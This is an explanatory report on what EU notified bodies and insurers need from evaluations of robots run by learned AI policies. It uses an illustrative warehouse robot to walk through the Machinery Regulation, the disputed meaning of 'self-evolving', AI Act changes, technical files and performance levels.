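# What insurers and conformity assessors need from evaluations of AI-driven robots

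## What do an assessor and an insurer each have to decide about a robot that learns?

Conformity assessment and insurance are two of the ways a robot's safety is formally judged before it works near people. An assessor checks whether the robot meets the legal safety requirements for products on sale. An insurer decides whether to cover the injuries and damage the robot may cause, and how much to charge. Both have decades of experience with machines that repeat movements an engineer programmed in advance. Robots that run on trained models behave differently, which changes what a test can show.

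### Programmed robots and learned ones

The programmer of a conventional industrial arm specifies positions, speeds and the order of steps. An inspector can work out from the program where the arm will go, and the arm will repeat the same movements each time the program runs.

A learned policy is a trained model that turns a robot's sensor readings and instructions into movements. The common kind takes in camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and the robot's own state, such as its joint positions, and outputs the next movements. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes this as the standard design. Developers train the policy on demonstrations, typically recordings of a person steering a robot through the task. The robot's movements in front of a particular shelf then depend on a very large set of numbers fixed in training,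 and nobody can tell from those numbers what the robot will do, so the way to find out is to run it and watch.

Watching a robot work also has limits, because a small change in the set-up can undo a good result. Hwang, Seo and Won (2026), in *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, ran five publicly released policies through table-top tasks in simulation. One of them, π0.5, succeeded in 108 of 120 attempts on the robot model used in its training. It succeeded in 25 when the robot's base was turned by 15 degrees, and in 11 with another manufacturer's gripper. Changing only how the gripper looked in the camera images, with its mechanics left alone, cut successes to 8. Another policy, X-VLA, was barely affected by the turned base (116 successes before, 114 after) but did as badly as π0.5 with the new gripper, so experience with one policy is a poor guide to the next. Some of these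 faults are easy to repair. Six short calibration movements brought π0.5 back to 110 on the turned base without any retraining, though somebody had to know that the base angle mattered.

Changes to the task can have the same effect. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), which also uses simulation, π0.5 succeeded more than 94% of the time on one set of tasks when the experimenters reworded the instruction or altered the objects, because the old movement still worked. Its success rate fell below 20% when the new scene or task required a different movement. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) similarly summarises earlier benchmarks as showing that policies of this kind are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting or background.

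All of these are failures to do the job. A robot can miss a box without hurting anyone, or do its job perfectly and still run over someone's foot. Relating task success to safety requires some vocabulary and an example machine to apply it to.

### A warehouse robot, and the terms that apply to it

This section and later ones use an invented robot as an example. It has a wheeled base and two arms, and a learned policy controls it as it picks goods from shelves and carries them to packing tables. A separate trained network detects people in the camera images and triggers a stop when someone comes too close. All figures for this robot are illustrative.

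The legal terms come from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. A *hazard* is a potential source of injury or damage to health. The warehouse robot's hazards include its rolling base, its swinging arms and a 15 kg box held at head height. *Harm* is the injury itself, such as a crushed toe or a broken wrist. *Risk* combines the probability of an injury with its severity, so a slow robot can carry less risk than a fast one even if it bumps into people just as often.

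A *safety function* reduces a risk, and its failure can increase that risk. The clearest example on this robot is the stop, which relies on the cameras, the network that detects people, the logic that sends the stop signal, and the brakes. If any of these fails, a person in the aisle is in more danger than the design intended. Picking goods is not a safety function, although the picking policy produces most of the movements that the stop has to protect people from. Of the robot's two trained models, therefore, only the detection network is part of a safety function. A blind spot in that network can lead to an injury as serious as the loss of a leg, whereas a clumsy picking policy costs the warehouse money.

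This robot could not easily do without the detection network. Under the Machinery Regulation, an autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, carry devices that detect nearby people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. Because warehouse staff share the aisles with the robot, an enclosed zone alone is not enough. This use of AI is common enough that EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French occupational-risk organisation, lists a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety.

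The last term, *operating conditions*, means the places, tasks, people and environment for which the maker claims the robot is safe. For the warehouse robot, these might be dry indoor floors, lit aisles at least two metres wide, boxes of up to 15 kg, a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, and adult staff who have had an introduction to the robot. The maker cannot define these conditions as narrowly as it likes, because the law also obliges it to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning unintended use that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, the maker can predict that a cleaner might kneel behind a pallet to wipe up a spill, or that a visitor might take a short cut through the aisle.

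Anyone who wants to reuse a test result has to consider the conditions it was obtained under. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), whose team included occupational-safety and product-certification experts, point out in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* that the industrial test methods for detecting people mostly assume healthy working adults who know about the risks at their workplace. In a supermarket, the same robot would meet toddlers, so a good result from a warehouse would be very weak evidence that it can reliably detect the people there.

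### CE marking and the notified body

In the European Union, machinery needs a CE marking before it goes on sale. According to *CE marking*, an EU guidance page for businesses, the mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the product met EU requirements when it went on the market, and no central EU body grants permission to use it. Many buyers nonetheless take the mark for an official seal of approval.

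The statement must be based on a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether the product meets the legal requirements. The maker may do this alone for most kinds of machinery. It assesses the risks, designs the machine to remove or reduce them, compiles the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the mark. National authorities can ask for the documents afterwards.

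For certain categories of product, the law allows only a *notified body*, an organisation designated by an EU state, to carry out the assessment. These categories include some safety functions that rely on machine learning, and the next section explains which ones. A notified body is often a commercial testing company, and the maker chooses it and pays its fees. To keep its judgement independent, the Machinery Regulation bars the body and its assessors from designing, making, selling, buying or using the machines they assess, and from consultancy work that conflicts with their independence. The assessors' pay may not depend on the number of assessments they carry out or on their results.

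In a type-examination, the notified body studies the technical documentation and examines a specimen that represents the planned production. If the type meets the requirements, the body issues a certificate; otherwise, it must refuse and give detailed reasons. The body's identification number appears beside the CE marking on certified machines, so a marking without a number means that no notified body was involved in it. Even with a certificate, the maker still signs the declaration and remains responsible for the machine.

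### Two decisions about one machine

An underwriter is the person or firm that decides whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price. Underwriters may read the same test reports as assessors, but they use them to make a different decision.

| | Conformity assessor | Underwriter |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the decision | A product type: every robot built to one design | One customer's robots, at that customer's sites |
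| Question | Does the type meet each stated requirement? | How often will losses occur, and how large will they be? |
| Possible answers | Yes or no, sometimes with conditions attached | Cover or no cover, with a price, limits and exclusions |
| How long the answer holds | At most five years for a type-examination certificate | One policy period, commonly a year |
| Cost of a wrong yes | An unsafe type reaches many workplaces | The insurer pays out more than it collected |

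An underwriter can charge a higher premium for a greater risk, but an assessor cannot accept a higher fee in place of an unmet requirement. Motor insurers know that some of their drivers will have accidents, and they stay in business because they can estimate roughly how many. Similarly, a robot that occasionally knocks over a shelf may be insurable, while a certified robot may not be if the underwriter cannot estimate how often it will hurt someone.

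The assessor's yes or no takes more judgement than it appears to in the table. The legal requirements are broad, and a maker that cannot meet their objectives under the state of the art must come as close as possible. Someone has to judge how close that is. The assessor also needs the robot to stay the same after the assessment. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that robot-safety standards assume a machine's behaviour stays as it was at certification. However, a maker can replace a learned policy overnight.

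An underwriter, unlike an assessor, also has to work out who would be liable for a loss. Sonal Madhok, an analyst at the Willis Research Network, which belongs to an insurance broker, gives the example of a humanoid robot that drops a heavy box on a contractor in a warehouse. The manufacturer may be liable for a design flaw, the software developer for an algorithm that misjudged the robot's balance, the operator for poor training, or the maintenance firm for a faulty sensor. Each may hold a different policy with a different insurer. An underwriter who covers only the warehouse operator needs to know how much of the total loss the operator would bear. Madhok also reports that insurers are adding questions about AI and its controls to their application forms, and that good answers may earn a customer better terms, while weak controls may lead to exclusions or higher rates.

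### Two failures in 500 trials

Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot sends a test dummy into its path 500 times, and the robot fails to stop in two of those trials. That is a big test by research standards, because Liao and colleagues put the usual number of trials for a learned policy below 15 per task. The observed failure rate is 0.4%. If the trials were independent and alike, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to about 1.4%, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower than the observed rate.

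An assessor would want to know what happened in the two failures before using the percentage. The network may have missed the dummy, which would be a fault in the trained model, or it may have detected the dummy in time but the brakes were slow, which would be an ordinary engineering problem. The assessor would also ask which software version was running and whether the maker intends to sell that version. Memmesheimer and colleagues describe third-party assessment as typically combining a review of design documents or source code with practical experiments, so the maker should expect to share those files as well as repeat the trials.

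The assessor also has to settle whether the test dummy is a fair stand-in for a person before the count of 2 in 500 means much. For certain laser-based detectors, one standard prescribes cylindrical or conical test pieces in several finishes, including a black material that reflects 1.8% of the light, about as much as black corduroy trousers. The standard for driverless industrial trucks has two cylinders, one for a standing person and one for a person lying down. Such pieces make sense for a sensor that measures reflected light, but a network trained on pictures of people might ignore a black cylinder and still detect every worker, or detect the cylinder and miss the workers.

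If the failures happened within the stated operating conditions and the maker cannot explain them, the application will probably fail despite the 498 good stops. A notified body that finds a requirement unmet must ask for corrective action and withhold the certificate. The assessor also cannot simply compare 0.4% with a permitted limit, because engineers grade the reliability of a safety function by its dangerous failures per hour, and the test counted failures per trial. Converting failures per trial into failures per hour requires knowing how often people step in front of the robot.

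An underwriter first needs to know how often people cross the robots' path. Suppose two customers have identical robots, which would carry the same certificate. In one customer's warehouse, the robots work mostly at night and a person crosses their path 50 times a year. In the other's, they share the aisles with staff all day and it happens 20,000 times a year. If the robots fail to stop in 0.4% of these encounters, the first customer can expect one failure every five years and the second 80 a year. Given the confidence interval for the failure rate, the second customer's figure could be anywhere from 10 to 280.

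A failure to stop does not always lead to a claim, so the underwriter next needs to know how severe the outcome could be. That depends on how fast the robot is moving at that point in the aisle, what it is carrying, and whether the worker has room to step aside. Most of the 80 failures might startle a worker without injuring anyone, but the test with the dummy can't show this. The cause of the two failures also matters again here, because if the network overlooks people in dark clothing, every robot that runs it will overlook them, at this customer's site and at all the others. Madhok describes reinsurers, the firms that insure insurers, as already studying software faults that could affect large numbers of robots at once. An assessor assumes that all robots of one type share their faults, because the certificate covers the type. An insurer covering forty warehouses that all run the same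 network could face forty sets of claims from a single blind spot.

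## When must an outside body assess a robot's AI?

Makers may assess most machinery themselves, but Annex I of the European Union's Machinery Regulation lists categories with stricter rules. Part B of the list has nineteen categories, including circular saws, metal presses and chainsaws. Makers may still assess these themselves if they build to harmonised standards (European standards cited in the EU's Official Journal) that cover all the relevant requirements for that category. For the six categories in Part A, the maker must use an outside assessor, called a notified body, whatever standards it follows.

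### Items 5 and 6

Two of the six categories in Part A, items 5 and 6, are relevant to robots that use machine learning. Both concern systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure a safety function. The other four categories involve no software: detachable drive shafts, guards for those shafts, vehicle lifts, and cartridge-powered tools such as nail guns.

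The two items differ in how the system reaches the market. Item 5 covers safety components, which the law defines as parts sold separately, including software. A company that sells a trained person detector to several robot makers would fall under it. Item 6 covers machines with such a system built in, where nobody has sold the system separately. A robot maker that buys a detector already certified under item 5 does not need a second certificate merely for building it into a robot.

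Article 25 gives the maker three procedures to choose from, all of which involve a notified body:

- **Type-examination.** Once the notified body has certified the design, the maker ensures that every robot it builds matches it.
- **Full quality assurance.** The notified body approves and monitors the maker's whole system for designing, building and testing its machines. This may suit a firm that releases many variants.
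- **Unit verification.** The notified body examines each individual machine, which is practical for a single custom installation but hardly for a fleet of 400 robots.

The law's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start, give the lawmakers' reasons for including learned systems. Products were on the older list because they were dangerous to use, as when a hand is near a saw blade, or because they had a critical protective function. Learned safety functions are on the new list because of their "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", which might make harm more likely and more severe.

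Article 6 also sets conditions for adding categories to Part A. A category must present a serious inherent risk and meet at least one of four further conditions. Two of these fit learned safety functions well: a lack of harmonised standards, and uncertainty in the existing methods of risk assessment for a new technology. A record of accidents can also qualify a category but isn't required. The Commission may move a category from Part A to Part B as the technology and evidence develop, so the obligation to use a notified body could weaken once good standards exist.

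### Only the embedded system

An assessment under item 6 covers only the embedded system, so one small network does not bring the entire robot before a notified body. The notified bodies agreed on this in sheet CNB/M/00.513, part of the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026). Their committee approved the sheet's answer in June 2025, and the Machinery Expert Group endorsed it that November. The sheets are general guidance for notified bodies and do not have the force of law, but the law is clear on this point, since item 6 ends with the words "in respect only of those systems".

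The maker therefore remains the sole assessor of the warehouse robot's arms, wheels, battery and picking policy. Neither the law nor the sheet settles where the embedded system ends. A notified body could treat everything involved in stopping the robot, from cameras to brakes, as one system, or it could examine only the network and its inputs and leave the maker to assess the brakes. The second choice would make the certificate much less informative, so an underwriter should find out which parts it covers.

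### Does a frozen network evolve?

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Most of the disagreement over the term concerns a very common kind of network, which the maker trains, tests and then freezes, so that it stays the same until someone installs a new version. The warehouse robot's person detector is one example.

On the broad reading, a frozen network counts as self-evolving because its behaviour evolved during training. Pierrick Balaire (2025) of Intertek, a testing company that sells assessments, argues for this view. He acknowledges that only a small subset of AI applications keep learning in operation, but he expects the law to cover pre-trained classifiers, systems adapted from foundation models and even policies frozen after reinforcement learning. His wording is cautious ("suggests", "appears to"), and he names no authority that has confirmed the view.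 Gowling WLG's *UK machinery legislation*, a law firm's briefing, states more categorically that any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions will need certification by a notified body.

The narrow reading covers only systems that can still change themselves in use. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) told clients in a presentation that fully trained systems are not covered. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that fully trained systems matter most in practice.

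Commercial interest only partly explains these positions. Intertek and the five TÜV testing companies that own TÜV AI.Lab would all gain business if the broad reading prevailed, yet TÜV AI.Lab takes the narrow one. However, its paper was written to persuade lawmakers to keep product sectors in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and that argument is stronger if the Machinery Regulation covers very little AI.

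The machine builders' position is less settled. Jacob Gorenflos López (2025), in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a presentation for the German machinery federation VDMA, described a range from software that cannot learn or develop and performs certain fixed functions to software that can learn and develop and whose functions nobody has fully specified. He saw many possible gradations in between and did not say where a frozen network belongs. An earlier industry paper, *Industry calls on the EU legislators to respect NLF principles* (2023), recommended limiting the AI Act's coverage of products to those "with evolving behaviour", in line with the machinery negotiations. The paper evidently uses the phrase to mean something narrower than AI in general.

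### The two readings against the legal text

The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" favours the narrow reading, because the term suggests behaviour that changes by itself, and a frozen network's behaviour does not. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French technical reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties that together identify the products needing a notified body. If training alone made a system self-evolving, the second property would be redundant.

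Other passages support this reading. The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that may arise over the machine's life from "an intended evolution" of its behaviour, which makes little sense for a network that stays the same. The requirements for control systems also mention a learning phase. In the lecture slides *Die neue Maschinen-VO (EU) 2023/1230*, Kirsch (2025) takes one of these requirements to mean that the machine must stay within its maker's limits even while it continues to learn. Kirsch also points out that the Commission's original proposal explicitly covered artificial intelligence, whereas the final law avoids the term. Lawmakers could have kept this wider term if they had wanted to include every trained network.

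The broad reading has better support in the recitals, which are not binding but which courts use to interpret the articles. Learning after sale is not one of the four characteristics that put learned safety functions on the list. A frozen network has at least two of the four, because it depends on its training data and nobody can tell how it will behave by inspecting its weights. It can also be autonomous and connected, which are the other two.

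DGUV Forum (2025), the magazine of Germany's statutory accident insurers, states that classical methods cannot provide a rigorous safety proof for AI systems, even though they are deterministic at their core, because tiny changes in the surrounding conditions can affect what the systems do. The policies that failed in simulation when the robot's base was turned by 15 degrees were not learning at the time either.

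Recital 55 is the passage closest to a definition, and both sides rely on it. It exempts software that is incapable of learning or evolving *and* is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen detector arguably meets the first condition. The second is harder to argue, because no programmer wrote the rules for recognising a person; the network learned to do this from images. Osborne Clarke's slides present the two conditions as separate exemptions and list completed training as a third, but the recital joins the first two with "and" and does not mention the third.

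Perhaps the best argument for the broad reading is that the narrow one leaves items 5 and 6 with almost nothing to cover. The Machinery Regulation prohibits machine-generated changes to settings or rules, including during learning, if those changes could create a hazardous situation. A person detector that went on learning in a warehouse might learn to ignore people who kneel, so its maker would have to rule out such changes before selling it. DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, has a similar principle that continuously learning systems may have no dangerous influence on safety functions. Under these constraints, few makers are likely to sell a safety function that keeps learning. It would be strange for lawmakers to create two categories of mandatory outside assessment for products that hardly anyone can sell.

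The broad reading therefore seems somewhat more likely to prevail for safety functions, though the wording leaves real doubt. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, and until it does, national authorities could reach different conclusions about the same robot.

A maker also has to consider what happens if it is wrong. If it obtains a certificate that turns out to be unnecessary, it loses fees and some months. If it assesses the detector alone and an authority later adopts the broad reading, it will have sold robots without a mandatory certificate, and the authority can order it to correct the problem or withdraw the robots. The second mistake would also concern the maker's insurer.

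### The missing chapter of the Guide

The Commission's official Guide to the Machinery Regulation is the obvious place to resolve the dispute. Although the Guide is not binding, authorities and assessors give it weight. Gorenflos López suggested in September 2025 that it might clarify the matter, but by late 2026 it had not.

IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a web page that the CE-marking software company keeps up to date, tracks the drafting of the Commission's Guide of the same name. The editors began in January 2025 and assigned AI-based safety functions to a subgroup on functional safety. In April 2026 the Machinery Expert Group decided that the Guide should focus on cybersecurity and AI. The first four chapters, which the group endorsed on 5 November 2026, cover protection against corruption of software and data, restraint systems, vibration,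 and contact with overhead power lines. In October, the editors had not yet fully approved the draft on AI-based safety functions and were still finishing the explanations on autonomous mobile machines. Both chapters matter for the warehouse robot. The Commission still planned to publish the complete Guide in the last quarter of 2026, which would leave makers a few weeks at most before the law applies.

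The new law still applies from 20 January 2027. Kirsch describes this date as a fixed cut-off, with no period in which makers may choose between the old law and the new one. Notified bodies can issue certificates earlier, but makers can use them only from that date. Industry had asked for a delay of at least 24 months, but dropped the request in March 2026. Trade unions opposed the delay, which would have kept workers under the Machinery Directive of 2006 for at least two more years. The Commission had reported as early as 2020 that existing product-safety law, including that Directive, had gaps on AI and robotics.

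### How the AI Act now reaches machinery

Until July 2026, a robot with a learned safety function was due to come under two laws at once. The AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" AI systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component of the product or the product itself, and if the product law requires third-party assessment of the product. Annex I of the AI Act lists those product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, the high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the product law. For products under Section B, most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and the EU is to write corresponding requirements into the product law instead.

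The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It also obliges the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are laws that the Commission adopts under powers given to it by Parliament and the Council. These acts have to reflect the AI Act's rules on:

- risk management, data governance and technical documentation
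- record-keeping, transparency and human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents

The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own duties begin for AI in other products.

Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, makers may rely on the harmonised standards written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that follows them is presumed to conform to the Machinery Regulation's requirements for such systems. The maker must still use a notified body, because Part A requires one regardless of standards. The presumption is also unavailable until the standards exist. In September 2025, Gorenflos López reported that most of them were scheduled for the second half of 2026 and estimated that they would probably be at least twelve months late.

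VDMA had welcomed the idea of the move as a way to reduce bureaucracy, but during the negotiations it complained that lawmakers were adding complicated new provisions, and it preferred keeping the original rules to a halfway solution. TÜV AI.Lab examined twelve sets of EU product rules and found only partial AI-specific requirements for machinery and none in the other eleven. It predicted that removing all these sectors from the AI Act would leave a regulatory gap of five to ten years. Lawmakers moved only machinery and set the Commission a deadline for its AI requirements. If the Commission meets the deadline, these requirements will arrive no later than those for other products.

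The dispute over "self-evolving" also affects this part of the law. An AI system is high-risk only if its product requires third-party assessment, and for most robots, items 5 and 6 determine whether it does. If the narrow reading is right, a frozen detector built into a robot would not need assessment by a notified body in 2027 and would probably also be exempt from the new AI requirements in 2028.

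### What applies from January 2027

For about eighteen months, the Machinery Regulation will apply to learned robots without the additional AI requirements, but it will still impose substantial obligations. Neither a fault in the control system's hardware or logic nor a reasonably foreseeable attack by outsiders may lead to a hazardous situation. The robot must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and must record any intervention in that software. A log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale must remain available for five years. These rules apply to every machine they are relevant to, so TÜV AI.Lab goes too far when it describes fully trained systems as outside the Machinery Regulation. On the narrow reading, such systems avoid only assessment by a notified body and the rules specific to self-evolving machines.

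Those specific rules apply to machines with self-evolving behaviour that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine may not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. It must also record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep them for a year. The warehouse robot therefore may or may not have to store a record of each decision to stop or not to stop, depending on how the same disputed phrase is read. These records would be very useful to an insurer after an accident, but the law requires them only so that the maker can demonstrate conformity to a national authority. An insurer that wants to see them will need a contract that gives it access.

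The AI Act's more detailed duties do not apply during the eighteen months. TÜV AI.Lab names data governance, transparency, human oversight and AI risk management as areas with no equivalent in product law. Suppose the maker trained its person detector almost entirely on images of standing adults, and the robot fails to stop for a kneeling cleaner. An assessor in March 2027 could still refuse a certificate because this is a hazardous situation in foreseeable use, but could not yet cite a requirement that the training data be representative.

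The notified bodies' own guidance is also out of date. In sheet CNB/M/00.514, endorsed in November 2025, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery stated that bodies assessing items 5 and 6 would also be entitled to check the AI Act's high-risk requirements. That statement relied on an article of the AI Act that has not applied to machinery since the July 2026 amendment.

### Classifying the warehouse robot

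The maker has to classify the warehouse robot's two trained models separately. The person detector clearly meets three of the four elements of item 6: it uses machine learning, it ensures a safety function (the stop), and it is built into the robot and has not been sold separately. The fourth element, self-evolving behaviour, is uncertain for a frozen network but more likely than not present. The detector therefore probably falls under item 6, and a careful maker would plan for assessment by a notified body.

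On the narrow reading, whether outside assessment is required depends on how the detector is sold, because Part B lists protective devices that detect people as a separate category.

| How the detector is sold | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Built into the robot by its maker | Item 6: notified body assesses the embedded system | Not listed: maker assesses it alone |
| Sold separately as a safety component | Item 5: notified body assesses the component | Part B: notified body, unless the device follows harmonised standards that cover it fully |

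A supplier has less freedom under the lower right-hand cell than it may seem. Standards for laser-based detectors have existed for years, but the supplier of a trained camera network would struggle to find a harmonised standard that covers everything relevant to its product. Without one, it would need a notified body even though its network is not self-evolving. Oddly, under the narrow reading, the same frozen network would therefore need outside assessment when a supplier sells it to robot makers, but not when a robot maker trains it in-house.

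The picking policy probably does not need outside assessment on either reading, because picking goods is not a safety function. The policy can injure people, for example by swinging a box into someone's head, but so can an ordinary motor. The maker must address that danger in its own risk assessment.

The classification would change if the maker gave the policy a protective role, for example by training it to slow the arms near people and counting this slowing as one of the robot's safety measures. The policy would then ensure a safety function, and the notified body would have to assess a much larger and less predictable model than the detector. Makers therefore have a good reason to give protective tasks to a system separate from the policy.

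The delegated acts due by 2028 could also affect the picking policy. The AI Act's amended definition treats a component as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. The recitals to the amendment stress the first test and exclude systems intended solely for automation, convenience or better performance. But the definition still includes the second test, which a policy that controls two arms in a shared aisle could easily meet. If the robot needs a notified body because of its detector, the policy might also be high-risk. It would help if the Commission settled this point when it drafts the acts.

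### The United States and China

In the United States, the maker could sell the same robot without any outside assessment of its detector. Federal law places the main duty on the employer, who must keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces this duty, has no standard specific to robots. A maker that wants independent evidence can pay a private laboratory to test its robot against a published standard, such as UL 3300 for service robots, and list it as certified. Simbe's Tally robot, which drives through shops and scans the shelves, has a UL 3300 certificate, which may reassure a retailer or its insurer.

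China's national certification scheme for robots, the CR mark, is also voluntary. A company selling the warehouse robot in all three markets would probably have to commission an outside assessment of its person detector only for the European market.

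## What does a notified body examine, and in what form?

Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot applies, as a precaution, for a type-examination of its person detector. It may choose its notified body, but it can apply to only one, because the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires it to declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another. A body that refuses a certificate must inform the others, so the maker could not hide the refusal if it then applied to a more lenient body.

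The application consists mainly of the technical documentation, usually called the technical file, and access to at least one specimen of the product. The assessment covers only the embedded system, but the specimen will in practice be a whole robot, because the stop depends on how high the cameras sit and how fast the brakes respond. The body can ask for more specimens if it needs them for its tests.

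### The technical file

Annex IV of the Regulation lists what the file must contain. The table applies its main items to the detector.

| Required content | What the maker might supply for the detector |
|---|---|
| Complete description and intended use | Cameras, network version, stop logic, and operating conditions such as lit aisles and adult staff |
| Risk assessment, with the requirements that apply, the protective measures and the remaining risks | The danger of the robot hitting someone, the stop as the protective measure, and the people the network may still miss |
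| Drawings and circuit diagrams, with explanations | Camera positions and fields of view, and the wiring from the computer to the brakes |
| Harmonised standards applied, in full or in part, and any other specifications used instead | A harmonised standard for the stop circuit and perhaps an automotive specification for the network |
| Reports of calculations, tests and inspections | Braking distances, reliability calculations, and trials with dummies and people |
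| Instructions for use | Lighting needed, cleaning of the cameras, and a way to test the stop |
| Source code or programming logic of safety-related software, under conditions discussed below | Code that runs the network and sends the stop signal |
| For sensor-fed or autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data: a description of the system's capabilities and limitations, and of the data, development, testing and validation | Where the training images came from, how the maker tested the network, and where it performs badly |

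The last row matters most for a learned system, and its wording is loose. The maker must provide a description of the data only "where appropriate", and need not provide the data itself. A description such as "two hundred thousand images from twelve warehouses" might satisfy the text, but an examiner would still not know how many of those images show someone kneeling.

The instructions raise a more practical problem because users must be able to test the safety functions, where applicable, with equipment and a procedure supplied by the maker. A user can test a laser scanner by holding a test piece in front of it, but a network trained on pictures of people may ignore a test piece. The maker would then need another check that a shift supervisor can repeat, such as walking towards the robot along a marked line. That would show that the cameras, the computer and the brakes work, but it would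 reveal very little about whether the network would detect a kneeling cleaner.

### Source code and tests

It is not entirely clear whether a notified body can demand the source code. Annex IV includes the code in the file, but makes this conditional on a reasoned request from a national authority that needs it to check conformity, and the item does not mention notified bodies. But the maker must submit the file that Annex IV describes, and the notified body may disregard only two items in it, both about keeping production in line with the design. For the full-quality-assurance procedure, the Regulation lists the source-code item among those that go to the notified body. The notified body therefore has a good legal argument for seeing the code. It can also withhold the certificate if the evidence does not convince it, which gives the maker a practical reason to provide the code.

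For a neural network, the code may be the least informative part. A few hundred lines can define the network's structure, but its behaviour depends on millions of trained numbers and the images used to set them. The Regulation does not specify whether "programming logic" includes either. An examiner would probably learn more from a working copy of the network, which they could test on images the maker has never seen.

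The Regulation requires the notified body to carry out "appropriate examinations and tests, or have them carried out". Its wording seems to allow witnessed tests, in which the maker runs the trials and an assessor watches, though it does not mention them.

The purpose of the tests depends on whether the maker followed a harmonised standard. If it did, the notified body checks that it applied the standard correctly. If not, the body must decide whether the maker's own solution meets the legal requirement. The examiner can mostly check brakes and wiring against a standard, but must use much more judgement on the network, because no harmonised standard explains how to show that a trained network detects people reliably enough.

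### The task and movement space

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, on the safety and reliability of control systems, is the legal requirement most specific to this kind of machine. The part that applies to every machine covers errors in the control system's logic as well as faults, so it arguably extends to a network that misreads a scene while every component works. The maker must also establish the limits of the machine's safety functions in the risk assessment. For the detector, these might be a range of eight metres, a minimum light level, and the postures and clothing for which the maker has evidence.

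The Regulation's requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour include a ban on "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". The manufacturer defines that task and space, and the Regulation prescribes no format for the definition.

The movement space is fairly easy to define. For the warehouse robot, it could be a map of the aisles, a maximum height and reach for the arms, and the top speed of 1.5 metres per second. Ordinary software can check every commanded movement against these limits, and an examiner can try to make the robot exceed them.

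A task is harder to define in a way that anyone can check. "Pick boxes of up to 15 kg from shelves and put them on packing tables" is a reasonable description, but it leaves open whether the robot may push one box aside with another, or put a box down where someone is resting a hand. Both movements stay within the permitted map, height and speed. The problem grows if the policy accepts instructions in ordinary language, because staff could then ask for things the maker never considered. The maker could restrict instructions to a fixed list, which would give the examiner a finite number of tasks to try, but the policy could still carry out those tasks in an unlimited number of ways.

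This requirement also fits badly with the division of work between the maker and the notified body. The picking policy produces the movements that might go beyond the task, and the detector can only stop the robot. On the broad reading of "self-evolving", the prohibition also applies to the policy. But the policy is outside item 6, so the maker alone would judge whether it stays within its task. Adding ordinary software to enforce the limits would not bring in the notified body either, because item 6 covers only systems that use machine learning.

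### Performance levels

A safety function's performance level (PL) is a grade based on its dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect someone who needs it. ISO 13849-1, the standard on safety-related parts of control systems, defines five levels.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average continuous running time per failure |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
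| PL b | 1 in 333,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| PL c | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 333,000 | 38 to 114 years |
| PL d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| PL e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

These times are for one machine. Forty robots that each run 5,000 hours annually accumulate 200,000 hours a year, so at the weak end of PL d the fleet would have about one dangerous failure every five years.

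The maker first determines the required level. ISO 13849-1 bases this on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could avoid it. The warehouse robot could cause an irreversible injury and staff share its aisles all day, but a person can often step away from a robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second, so the required level is PL d. If people had no realistic chance of stepping away, it would be PL e.

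The maker then has to show that its design reaches the level. Suppose the stop used a conventional laser scanner. The calculation starts with the average time before each component fails dangerously, which suppliers publish or the maker can estimate from the suppliers' data. A single chain of components that fails dangerously once in 100 years, or 876,000 hours, just misses PL d. The standard caps the claim for such a chain at 100 years, however good the parts are.

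A common solution is to add a second channel, so that two separate circuits can each apply the brakes, for instance. The maker gets credit for diagnostics, measured as the share of dangerous faults that the system detects by itself. The maker must also show that a single cause, such as overheating or a voltage spike, is unlikely to disable both channels.

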